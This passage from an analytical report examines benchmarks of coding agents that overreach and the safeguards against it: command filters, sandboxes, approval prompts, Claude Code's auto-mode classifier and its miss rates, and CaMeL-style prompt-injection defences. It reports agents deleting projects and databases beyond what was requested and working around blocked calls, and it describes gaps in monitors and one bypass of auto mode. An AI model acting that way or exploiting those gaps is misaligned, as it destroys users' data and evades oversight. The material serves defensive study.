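In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service. Each task comes in 32 wordings that differ in how clearly they state the action, the target and the possible consequences, while the files and the correct action stay the same. Agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs, depending on the model and harness. Counting only the runs in which the agent acted, the range is 55.8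 to 67.8 per cent. The paper's abstract gives this second range as if it applied to all runs.

| Benchmark | How the tasks arose | What counts as harm | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoElicit | Reworded until the tested agent did harm, up to ten rounds | Harm that an automated judge finds in the agent's actions | 58.2 to 86.7% of starting points |
| VeriHarm-Bench | Reworded until a weaker agent did damage, then filtered for quality | One specified kind of damage, alongside a completed task | 50.7 to 72.0% of tasks |
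| SABER, without attackers | Built around a risky shortcut or a warning sign | A harmful action, recommendation or change | 60.2 to 91.9% of runs, leaving out harmless failures |
| UnderSpecBench | Fixed tasks, each in 32 wordings | A change to the wrong thing, or a broader change than necessary | 27.0 to 46.3% of runs |
| OverEager-Bench | Scenarios with traps, checked against scripted agents | An unauthorised change or sensitive read | 0.2 to 27.7% of runs |

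SABER's scoring partly explains why its rates are high even though its designers didn't keep rewording requests until an agent failed. Hu and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent failed harmlessly or refused without good reason, and a judge model can add violations to those the rules find but can't remove any. Including the harmless failures lowers the rate for Opus 4.6 across all three groups from 54.7 to about 47 per cent.

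The benchmarks also differ in which errors they count. Jones and colleagues want to study misread intentions, so they exclude slips such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save, even though the user loses the file either way. UnderSpecBench and OverEager-Bench score the agent's actions regardless of its intent.

None of these rates can be used as the office agent's *e*, the chance in the expected loss formula that the agent does damage through its own error. To estimate *e*, the firm would have to run a random sample of its employees' actual requests on a copy of the shared folder and compare the files before and after. Older research can't provide the estimate either. ToolEmu, an early test of agent risk from 2024, had a language model imitate the tools, whereas most newer benchmarks give the agent real files and commands.

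### Do more capable models do less damage?

A weak agent may avoid damage because it can't work out how to do the task. In SABER's tests, DeepSeek-V3 failed without doing harm in 26.1 per cent of runs, compared with 13.8 per cent for the newer V3.2. The share of runs that ended in harm rose from about 54 to 69 per cent on the same tasks. The newer model got further, which gave it more chances to do damage.

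Model size made little difference in SABER, where Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model had a harm rate of 73.4 per cent and the smallest had a rate of 78.6 per cent. In UnderSpecBench, DeepSeek-V4 had both the highest rate of safe completion (36.8 per cent) and the highest rate of going wrong (46.3 per cent). It acted in 83 per cent of runs, while agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 acted in about half.

AutoElicit's results also give little evidence that more capable models do less harm. Claude 4.5 Opus did harm for 85.0 per cent of starting points in operating system tasks and 86.7 per cent in tasks with several applications, well above the rates for the smaller Haiku. However, the Opus test used a different sample, and the researchers didn't remove tasks on which Opus might have done harm anyway. The automated judge may also overstate the rate. In a test of Opus on especially severe operating system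 cases, the judge found harm in 93.3 per cent, and people confirmed 56.7 per cent.

The best evidence for improvement comes from VeriHarm-Bench, where the rate of harmful success fell from 72.0 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 56.2 per cent with Opus 5. The two models completed almost the same share of tasks, so the drop isn't due to Opus 5 failing more often. The difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol is within the margin of error.

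These results do not show that the four models are safer than the weaker agents used in the search. The weaker agents did damage on all 1,046 tasks only because the researchers kept just the tasks where this had happened. An agent's behaviour varies from run to run, so even the same weak agent would probably do damage on fewer of them on a second attempt. Chen, Wei and colleagues would have to rerun the weaker agents on the final 150 tasks to show whether the stronger models do damage less often.

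Together, the results suggest that a model's ability to finish tasks is a poor guide to how much damage it will do. A newer model may do less damage, but users can't infer this from its score on an ordinary coding test.

### Do clearer instructions help?

Agents make far fewer mistakes when a request names its exact target. Ji and colleagues compared requests that identify one object with requests for something like "the old one", which could match several. When agents acted on an exact request, they did what was asked and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of runs, compared with 8.6 per cent for the vaguest requests. Changes to the wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 per cent.

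Clearer wording about the intended action had a smaller effect. When agents acted, the result was safe in 50.9 per cent of runs with the clearest wording and 29.4 per cent with the vaguest. Agents were almost as likely to act when the wording placed the operation on a shared or live system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when the operation was contained (65.5 per cent), and they were no more accurate.

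If the employee asks the office agent to "clear out the old drafts", the agent has to decide which files are drafts and which are old. She would do better to list the files. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted more often when the target was exact (70.9 per cent of runs) than when it was vaguest (59.5 per cent). Combining these figures with the success rates gives safe completion in about 48 per cent of all runs with an exact target and 5 per cent with the vaguest. But the employee has to find the file names before she asks, and in a large clean-up that may be most of the work she wanted to delegate.

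Telling an agent what it may not touch works less consistently. Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code on 76 scenarios, with and without a passage that stated the limits of the user's consent. With GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, the passage cut the rate of overreach from 17.1 per cent to zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 the rate fell from 15.8 to 3.9 per cent, and with MiniMax-M2.7 from 21.1 to 3.9 per cent.

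The effect nearly disappeared across the main benchmark's 500 scenarios. With explicit limits, the rate was 2.6 percentage points lower for GLM-4.6 and 3.1 points lower for MiniMax-M2.7, and neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the 76 scenarios in the smaller set by hand and regard them as especially sensitive to this wording. Results on that set also varied between runs. Without the passage, MiniMax-M2.7 overreached in 21.1 per cent of scenarios on the first run and 6.6 per cent on the second.

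But the larger test doesn't rule out a benefit from stated limits. It compared groups of about 165 scenarios, so its margin of error is roughly seven points either way. The average benefit could be zero or nearly ten points, though probably not 17. Writing down the limits takes a minute and may prevent a serious loss, so it is worth doing even if the average benefit is small.

Warnings seem less effective when the agent has to find them itself. In SABER, agents did the most harm in the group where the warning sign was in the project's files. In OverEager-Bench, a hint in the project's README file, which explains the project to newcomers, lowered the rate by only one or two points. A user who relies on such a file should repeat important restrictions in the request.

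An agent can also respond to a vague request by asking a question. Haiku 4.5 did this in 38.3 per cent of UnderSpecBench runs in one harness and 44.5 per cent in another, while DeepSeek-V4 did it in 1.7 per cent. Haiku made unwanted changes in fewer runs than DeepSeek-V4 (about 28 per cent, compared with 46.3), but it also completed fewer tasks safely (about 20 per cent, compared with 36.8). The lower completion rate exaggerates the disadvantage of asking, because the benchmark counts a question as unfinished work, while a real user could answer it and the agent could then complete the task.

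### The disagreement over harnesses

Benchmark results conflict on whether a different harness would reduce the damage. In OverEager-Bench, the harness mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 went beyond the request in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Qu and colleagues attribute the low rate to OpenHands asking before it continues. OpenHands also completed more tasks (74.8 per cent across three models, compared with 69.9 per cent for Claude Code), so doing less work doesn't explain its low rate.

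Hu and colleagues found that the choice of harness made almost no difference to how often agents did harm. They ran 13 models in three harnesses on the same 100 tasks, and the average harm rates were 70.5, 67.8 and 68.0 per cent. UnderSpecBench, like SABER, found little effect on damage. Haiku 4.5 made unwanted changes in 27.9 per cent of runs in the OpenCode harness and 27.0 per cent in Claude Code. The harness did affect how often an agent asked questions. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, yet its rate of unwanted changes was about the same in both.

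These findings may be compatible. SABER compared three ways of running the agent loop under otherwise identical conditions, whereas OverEager-Bench compared finished products with their own rules about when to continue. A harness could prevent some of the damage by stopping for confirmation, but would have little effect if it only passed tool calls along.

OpenHands' advantage may not extend to deleting files. In a repeat of the benchmark with fewer models, OpenHands overreached in 20 per cent of runs on clean-up tasks, compared with 8 per cent for Claude Code. Those rates come from only a few dozen runs, too few to say which product is safer for such tasks.

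## Command filters, sandboxes and human approval

A harness can block a tool call before it does any damage. The major coding harnesses have up to four checks: rules on their built-in tools, filters on shell commands, a sandbox, and a request for the user's approval. A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks a command can reach.

A harmful command can pass all four. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks a coding agent to remove the files left over from the last build and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a routine command. The project's Makefile defines what `clean` deletes. In one project, the command deletes only the build folder, which the agent can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and the version history.

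### Rules on built-in tools

When an agent uses one of the harness's own tools to read, write or delete a file, the harness receives the tool's name and the file's path before the call runs. A rule can then allow the call, deny it or refer it to the user. The harness enforces the rule even if the model ignores its written instructions. Anthropic explains that prompt instructions affect what Claude tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a rule that denies a tool applies even in the mode that skips approval prompts.

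The office agent has no shell, so rules of this kind could cover everything it does to files. The firm could, for example, let it delete files only from a folder of drafts. But the rule would check only the path, so if the agent picked the wrong draft from that folder, the deletion would go ahead.

These rules don't cover the `make` command, because it runs through the shell. Zhong and colleagues identified 147 reports in which a guardrail had failed, and this gap appears in about half of them.

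They also found 130 reports in which a fixed policy didn't suit the task. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write anywhere in the project by default, and such access has let agents overwrite credentials and discard uncommitted work. Strict rules can also lead to damage if they prompt users to turn off protections. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

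### Why a filter can't know what a command does

Harnesses filter shell commands by comparing the text of each one with a list of patterns. A match can allow the command, deny it or prompt the user for approval. Claude Code comes with about 150 such rules and Codex with 120, while Cursor has none by default.

A call to a file-editing tool contains the change itself, but a shell command only names a program and its inputs. Its effect also depends on the program's code and on the files the program finds when it runs. In the `make` example, the command is identical in both projects, so a filter that reads only the command's text must either allow the source code to be deleted in one project or block a harmless build in the other.

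Many different commands can have the same effect, so a filter rule that blocks one leaves the others available. Adding rules blocks more of these commands, but not all of them. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports of filters that missed a command's real effect.

Wu and colleagues tested protection systems on 102 tasks in which a harmless request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With six existing systems, between 35.3 and 94.1 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The researchers' own system runs each command in a sandbox that it can roll back, then evaluates the changes it observes. It allowed harm in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0 per cent of the safe twins.

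Filters still stop some attacks. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted text in 23 coding tasks and switched the checks of six harnesses on and off, using the same model throughout. A list of forbidden commands lowered the attack success rate by 40.4 percentage points, and a list of permitted commands lowered it by 48.1. Neither list prevented much legitimate work. Each check had only two to four tasks of its own, so these figures can't be used to rank the checks. In some cases the agent reached the forbidden result in another way.

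### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox restricts a command and any programs it starts while they run, so the command's wording doesn't matter. A sandbox limited to the project folder would have stopped the agent that deleted a user's home directory because of an unquoted tilde.

A sandbox that confines the agent to the project folder wouldn't stop `make` from deleting the source code, because the code is in that folder and the agent needs permission to write there. A sandbox restricts actions by location, so it allows unwanted changes wherever it allows wanted ones. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they had been asked to do.

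Many sandboxes also restrict network access, which reduced attack success from 57.1 to 0.8 per cent in HarnessSecurity-Bench. But the attacks tested there consisted of contacting an outside server or sending it data, so the result does not measure protection against deleting local files, which requires no connection.

Blocking the network protects data on other machines. An agent deleted the PocketOS database by sending a request to Railway, which a sandbox without network access would have prevented. But blocking the network also stops the agent from doing legitimate work online. Zhu and colleagues found that it lowered the share of checks agents passed on their legitimate work by 24.5 percentage points, almost entirely because the failed steps needed the network.

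The equivalent protection for local files is a read-only mode. It cut attack success from 8.3 to 0.8 per cent in the same benchmark, but the share of checks that the agents' work passed fell by 34.0 percentage points, because much of that work was changing files.

Sandboxes can therefore be too strict and too loose at once. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports of such problems, including sandboxes that blocked test suites and project builds. When a command fails inside the sandbox, some harnesses offer to rerun it outside, and repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off. Some users never turn it on in the first place. In the versions that Zhong and colleagues examined, the sandbox was optional in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot, and OpenCode had none.

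### Approval prompts and fatigue

The user is the only reviewer who knows what she wanted. But an approval prompt usually shows her the text of a command, so she has to judge the command by its text, as the filter does. In the `make` example, she would see the same prompt in both projects. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most common form of prompt in released products is a raw command on a single line.

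Zhong and colleagues count 31 reports in which the approval prompt was uninformative. In their example, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense line of script with several commands, and has an option to skip approval for later commands that begin the same way.

In another 80 reports, the user had let the harness run everything without asking. People do this partly because a single session can produce hundreds of approval prompts. *Approval fatigue* is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve too many actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 people, of whom three said they read prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

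Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. Most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

In a controlled study that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

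The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more alert than usual. Neither difference easily explains the decline during a session, since the setting stayed the same. The decline also matters for Meta's Rule of Two, which accepts human approval as supervision, because a person who refuses only one dangerous command in seven provides little supervision.

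People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they disagree with the design rather than because of safety, but they can at least judge a plan by reading it.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second model. Anthropic released it in March 2026 as a research preview and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, though a project's settings files can't switch it on.

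A tool call takes one of three routes:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review, as do calls that match the user's narrower permission rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can check them later through version control.
3. The second model, called the classifier, reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

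The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. When it blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the tool results because they may contain planted text. A separate scan checks the tool results for planted text and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the agent's context.

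With this design, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent names a job in its next call, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. It also doesn't receive the contents of a Makefile that the agent has read but didn't write. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier the current state of the repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work.

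In the original tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The quick filter alone would have missed only 6.6 per cent of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

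With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history.

In the formula for expected loss, a check that misses a share m of harmful actions reduces the chance of an accident from e to m·e. If the office agent's errors resembled those 52 actions, its hypothetical error rate would fall from 0.1 to 0.017 per cent per run, and the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 runs from 63 to about 16 per cent.

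### Anthropic's case for the default

Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as approval prompts are in practice. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0 per cent of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6 per cent.

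Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded these sessions and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

For attacks through planted text, Anthropic cites the test it commissioned in July, in which no attack succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But the same models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09 per cent with no permission checks, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds.

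The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about second-model approval. It followed 19.03 per cent of the attacks with full access and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. In HarnessSecurity-Bench, 95.6 per cent of attacks succeeded when all approvals were skipped, and 29.2 per cent succeeded when a separate model reviewed permission requests. In both tests the reviewer prevented about 69 per cent of the successes. The match is probably a coincidence, but both figures suggest that such a reviewer stops many attacks and still lets a substantial share through.

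Auto-review checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review, and the reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720. In tests with synthetic cases, the model refused 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions and 99.3 per cent of actions caused by planted text.

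The second figure covers only theft and running an attacker's code, so it leaves out the kind of attack most likely to destroy a user's files. It falls to 90.2 per cent when Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because the harm wasn't serious enough.

### Objections to auto mode

In March, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he remained unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic, so the same defence may not give the same answer every time. He preferred a sandbox that uses fixed rules to limit access to files and network connections. He also noted that auto mode's default rules allow the agent to install packages that a project already lists, so they give no protection if an attacker has compromised one of those packages.

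By August, Willison had come to agree with Anthropic that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). But he pointed out that it missed 11 per cent of dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about planted text.

Ji, Li and colleagues had already published an independent test of accidental overreach, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They gave Claude Code 128 requests that were deliberately vague about the target, extent or risk of a change. Auto mode missed 81.0 per cent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because its classifier doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 36.8 per cent of all changes. Of the unauthorised actions it did review, it missed 70.3 per cent.

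| Actions tested | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: ordinary tool calls by employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: real overreach, 52 cases | 17% | Not measured |
| Anthropic: clearly dangerous commands in the tester study | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji, Li and colleagues: actions after vague requests | 81.0% | 31.9% of reviewed actions |

Ji, Li and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they tested a different kind of request. I think both figures are useful. Anthropic's applies to overreach that someone at the company recognised as such, and theirs to requests that leave the limits unclear. For a user who often writes vague requests, their higher figure may be the better guide. If it applied to the office agent, the chance of an accident in 1,000 runs would be about 56 per cent instead of 16. Their test predates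 the changes Anthropic made before August, so the current version may do better.

Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had got past auto mode with an attack that Rehberger says works 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions, but the risk to the user's machine is the same.

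Willison agreed with Rehberger that when an attacker may take an interest, the only safe way to run an agent is in a sandbox. That is a good argument against relying on auto mode alone. But a sandbox wouldn't stop the agent from deleting source code it has permission to change, and a classifier sometimes would. OpenAI similarly says its own product should complement good sandbox design rather than replace it.

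Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Planted text, honest error or both

Most of these checks act on what the agent tries to do, whatever the reason, so they can help against attacks and accidents alike:

| Check | Planted text | Honest error |
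| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules on built-in tools | Helps for the tools and paths it covers | Helps for the tools and paths it covers |
| Filter on shell commands | Helps until the attacker finds wording it doesn't match | Helps with familiar dangerous commands |
| Limits on files | Protects files outside the limits | Protects files outside the limits |
| Network block | Prevents theft over the network and damage to remote systems | Prevents damage to remote systems |
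| Human approval | Helps if the user can see the effect and pays attention | Helps if the user can see the effect and pays attention |
| Approval by a second model | Helps, but an attacker can search for what it misses | Helps most when the user's request is clear |
| Scan for planted text | Helps when it recognises the text | Doesn't help |

An attacker can keep looking for a gap in a check. A mistaken agent isn't trying to defeat the check, but it may still get around it, because agents usually look for another method when the harness refuses a call. Fixed limits on file and network access are therefore more dependable in both cases, but they can't protect the files that the agent needs to change.

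For the office agent, those files are the ones in the shared folder. The firm could require approval for every deletion, and since the agent has no shell, the prompt would name the actual file. If forty drafts produced forty prompts, the employee might approve them without reading. A single prompt listing all forty files would give her a better chance of spotting the final budget among them. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. She would then know how carefully to read the list.

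## Limiting authority and making actions reversible

Filters, tired employees and models that review actions all let some harmful actions through. A developer can prepare for this by giving the agent less power, keeping outsiders' text from influencing which actions it takes, and making its actions reversible.

### Excessive agency

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks. Its triggers for this one include both prompt injection and a model that simply performs badly. It names three causes:

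- **Excessive functionality.** A developer wants an agent to read documents and installs a connector that can also change and delete them. Or the developer tries a plugin, prefers another, and leaves the first one available to the agent.
- **Excessive permissions.** A tool meant for reading a database logs in with an account that can also alter and delete records, or a tool that serves one employee uses an account that can open everyone's files.
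- **Excessive autonomy.** The agent can delete a user's documents without anyone confirming it.

Practitioners moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in OWASP's August 2026 ranking of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection stayed first, although it would have missed the top ten if OWASP had ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases become public because teams work hard to prevent injection, but recorded incidents would also be rare if attackers seldom tried. Either way, it makes sense to follow OWASP's main advice, which is to assume that planted text will eventually get past the model and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

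### Removing tools and narrowing credentials

An agent that only summarises email does not need to delete or send it. OWASP recommends giving such an agent a read-only connector and a read-only login, and having the user send every draft herself. The connector and login restrictions are both useful because the first limits which operations the model can request, and the second limits what the mail service will accept, even if the agent finds another way to contact it.

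This matters most for agents with a shell, which can use any credentials they find, as PocketOS's agent did. Each credential the agent can reach should therefore work only in the environment the agent needs for its task. OWASP also advises developers to have the database or mail server check every request against its own rules instead of relying on a model to decide what is allowed.

A shell gives an agent far more power than most tasks need. If an agent only has to save its output, a tool that writes one file is enough. Even the search command `find` can run code on every file it matches, so *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing it with a tool that can only search. The paper also treats the user's own access rights as the upper limit for an agent's rights, which should be reduced further wherever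 possible. The office agent currently has all of the employee's rights. The firm could give it a separate account that can change only the subfolder where the department keeps drafts.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given time can also help. If the office agent can delete only ten files an hour, it needs 40 hours to delete 400, which gives someone time to notice. OWASP says such a limit reduces the damage without preventing it. The limit doesn't protect a valuable file if the agent deletes that file first.

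Least privilege is easiest to apply when an agent always does the same job. A general assistant needs to delete files for some tasks and only read them for others. The harness can enable only the tools each task needs, so that the office agent has no delete tool while it summarises mail. But when the employee asks it to clear out old drafts, it needs permission to delete files, and least privilege can't ensure that it deletes the right ones.

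### Six patterns for keeping planted text away from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so they propose six designs for agents with narrower abilities. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

The most restrictive design is the *action selector*. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of commands and never receives the results. An office agent built this way might offer a command to remove everything in the drafts subfolder. Text planted in a file couldn't influence the model because the model wouldn't read the file, but it also couldn't judge whether the file was a draft.

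With *plan-then-execute*, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness allows only those calls. If the employee asks for a summary of her mail, the plan contains no deletion, so a stranger's email can't add one. The email can still affect the inputs to the planned calls. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the message. A plan that includes a general delete call is riskier, because planted text might determine which file the agent deletes.

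The *map-reduce* pattern narrows that gap. A separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a tightly restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then acts on the combined answers. Planted text in one of the department's files can cause that file to be wrongly kept or removed, but it can't affect the reading model's answer about the current budget.

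Map-reduce is a special case of the *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison (2023) describes in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. His post starts from an email that tells an assistant to delete all the user's mail, the kind of attack that threatens the office agent. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can refer to without seeing their contents. Ordinary software fills in the values when it runs the tool.

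*Code-then-execute* extends this idea by having the privileged model write a whole program that can call tools and quarantined models. The remaining pattern, *context minimisation*, removes the user's words from the context once the model has turned them into a specific request, such as a database query. It guards against malicious users and against text that an honest user pasted in without reading it.

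In a case study of an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that a fixed plan would make the assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on outside text. This is a judgement about typical requests, and they report no measurements to support it. Other researchers have since measured the loss of usefulness for CaMeL, a code-then-execute system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, and found it considerable.

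### How CaMeL works

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) says that CaMeL addresses a flaw he had not noticed in his own dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never reads the notes, so the quarantined model has to find the address. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model then sends the document to the attacker without any change to its plan.

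CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one operation at a time. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from an untrusted email also counts as untrusted.
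4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It may then allow the call, block it or ask the user.

In the example with Bob, a policy could require the assistant to ask before sending mail to any address not on a trusted list.

CaMeL calls its tags "capabilities", but unlike Hardy's capabilities they only describe a value and don't themselves grant access to a file.

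For the office agent, the privileged model might write this program to clear out the drafts:

```
for file in list_folder("Budgets"):
    answer = quarantined_model("Is this a draft from last year?", file)
    if answer == "yes":
        delete(file)
```

A stranger's email can't add a step to this program. But a colleague could change the answer about a file by planting text in it, and with no policy on `delete`, the interpreter would delete the file. The firm could add a policy that allows the agent to delete files only from the drafts subfolder and requires the employee's approval when the decision depends on untrusted text. Every deletion in this program depends on such text, so each one would need her approval.

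CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain these policies, and that frequent questions may tire them. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They set no security policies, so their results show only the effect of separating the plan from untrusted data. Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. The largest drop was for GPT-4.1, from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the choice of attacks in the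 benchmark rather than general resistance.

On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Completion fell partly because the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before the tool has run. The researchers added a description of each tool's output format, without which CaMeL would have completed even fewer tasks.

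The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. An agent could treat text as data and then include it in its instructions to a second agent, which treated the text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by making agents pass instructions and data through separate channels. This lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average.

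*The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026) compared several defences on newly generated attack cases and reported less favourable figures. Without a defence, 17.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5 per cent, the lowest rate of any defence tested, but the agent completed only 27.5 per cent of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted text, 7.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 per cent of its tasks.

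Every figure in that comparison is a multiple of 2.5 per cent, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor, too few to show which gives better protection. The difference in completed tasks is too large to be chance. But PromptArmor relies on a model recognising an attack, whereas CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the plan however the attacker words it. A firm might accept CaMeL's lower task completion for an agent that can erase company records, and choose a defence that allows more tasks to be completed for an agent whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

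### Why a fixed plan doesn't prevent honest mistakes

CaMeL ensures that the plan comes from trusted input, but not that the plan is right. Suppose the employee asks the office agent to clear out last year's budget files, meaning only the drafts. The privileged model writes a program that deletes every budget file with last year's date, including the final budget. No outsider has influenced the program, so CaMeL runs it. A policy might block the deletion, but only if someone had written a rule to protect final budgets.

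A fixed plan may make some accidents more likely. An ordinary agent might stop after reading a note in the folder that says the auditors still need the drafts. CaMeL's privileged model never reads the folder, so it can respond to such a note only if its plan already includes a step for doing so. The tests of CaMeL didn't measure accidents, so it isn't clear how often this would matter.

A plan gives the user something to review before the agent deletes anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that making an agent's actions and data explicit could lead to better approval systems. But most office workers can't check a Python program, so the harness would have to turn it into something readable, such as a list of the files the program will delete.

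The office agent's hypothetical expected loss was £4 per run, half from planted text and half from its own errors. If CaMeL reduced the chance of obeying planted text by the same proportion as in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the total would fall to about £2.03, almost all of it from the agent's own errors.

### Soft deletion, backups and delayed sending

Recovery reduces the loss from attacks and accidents alike.

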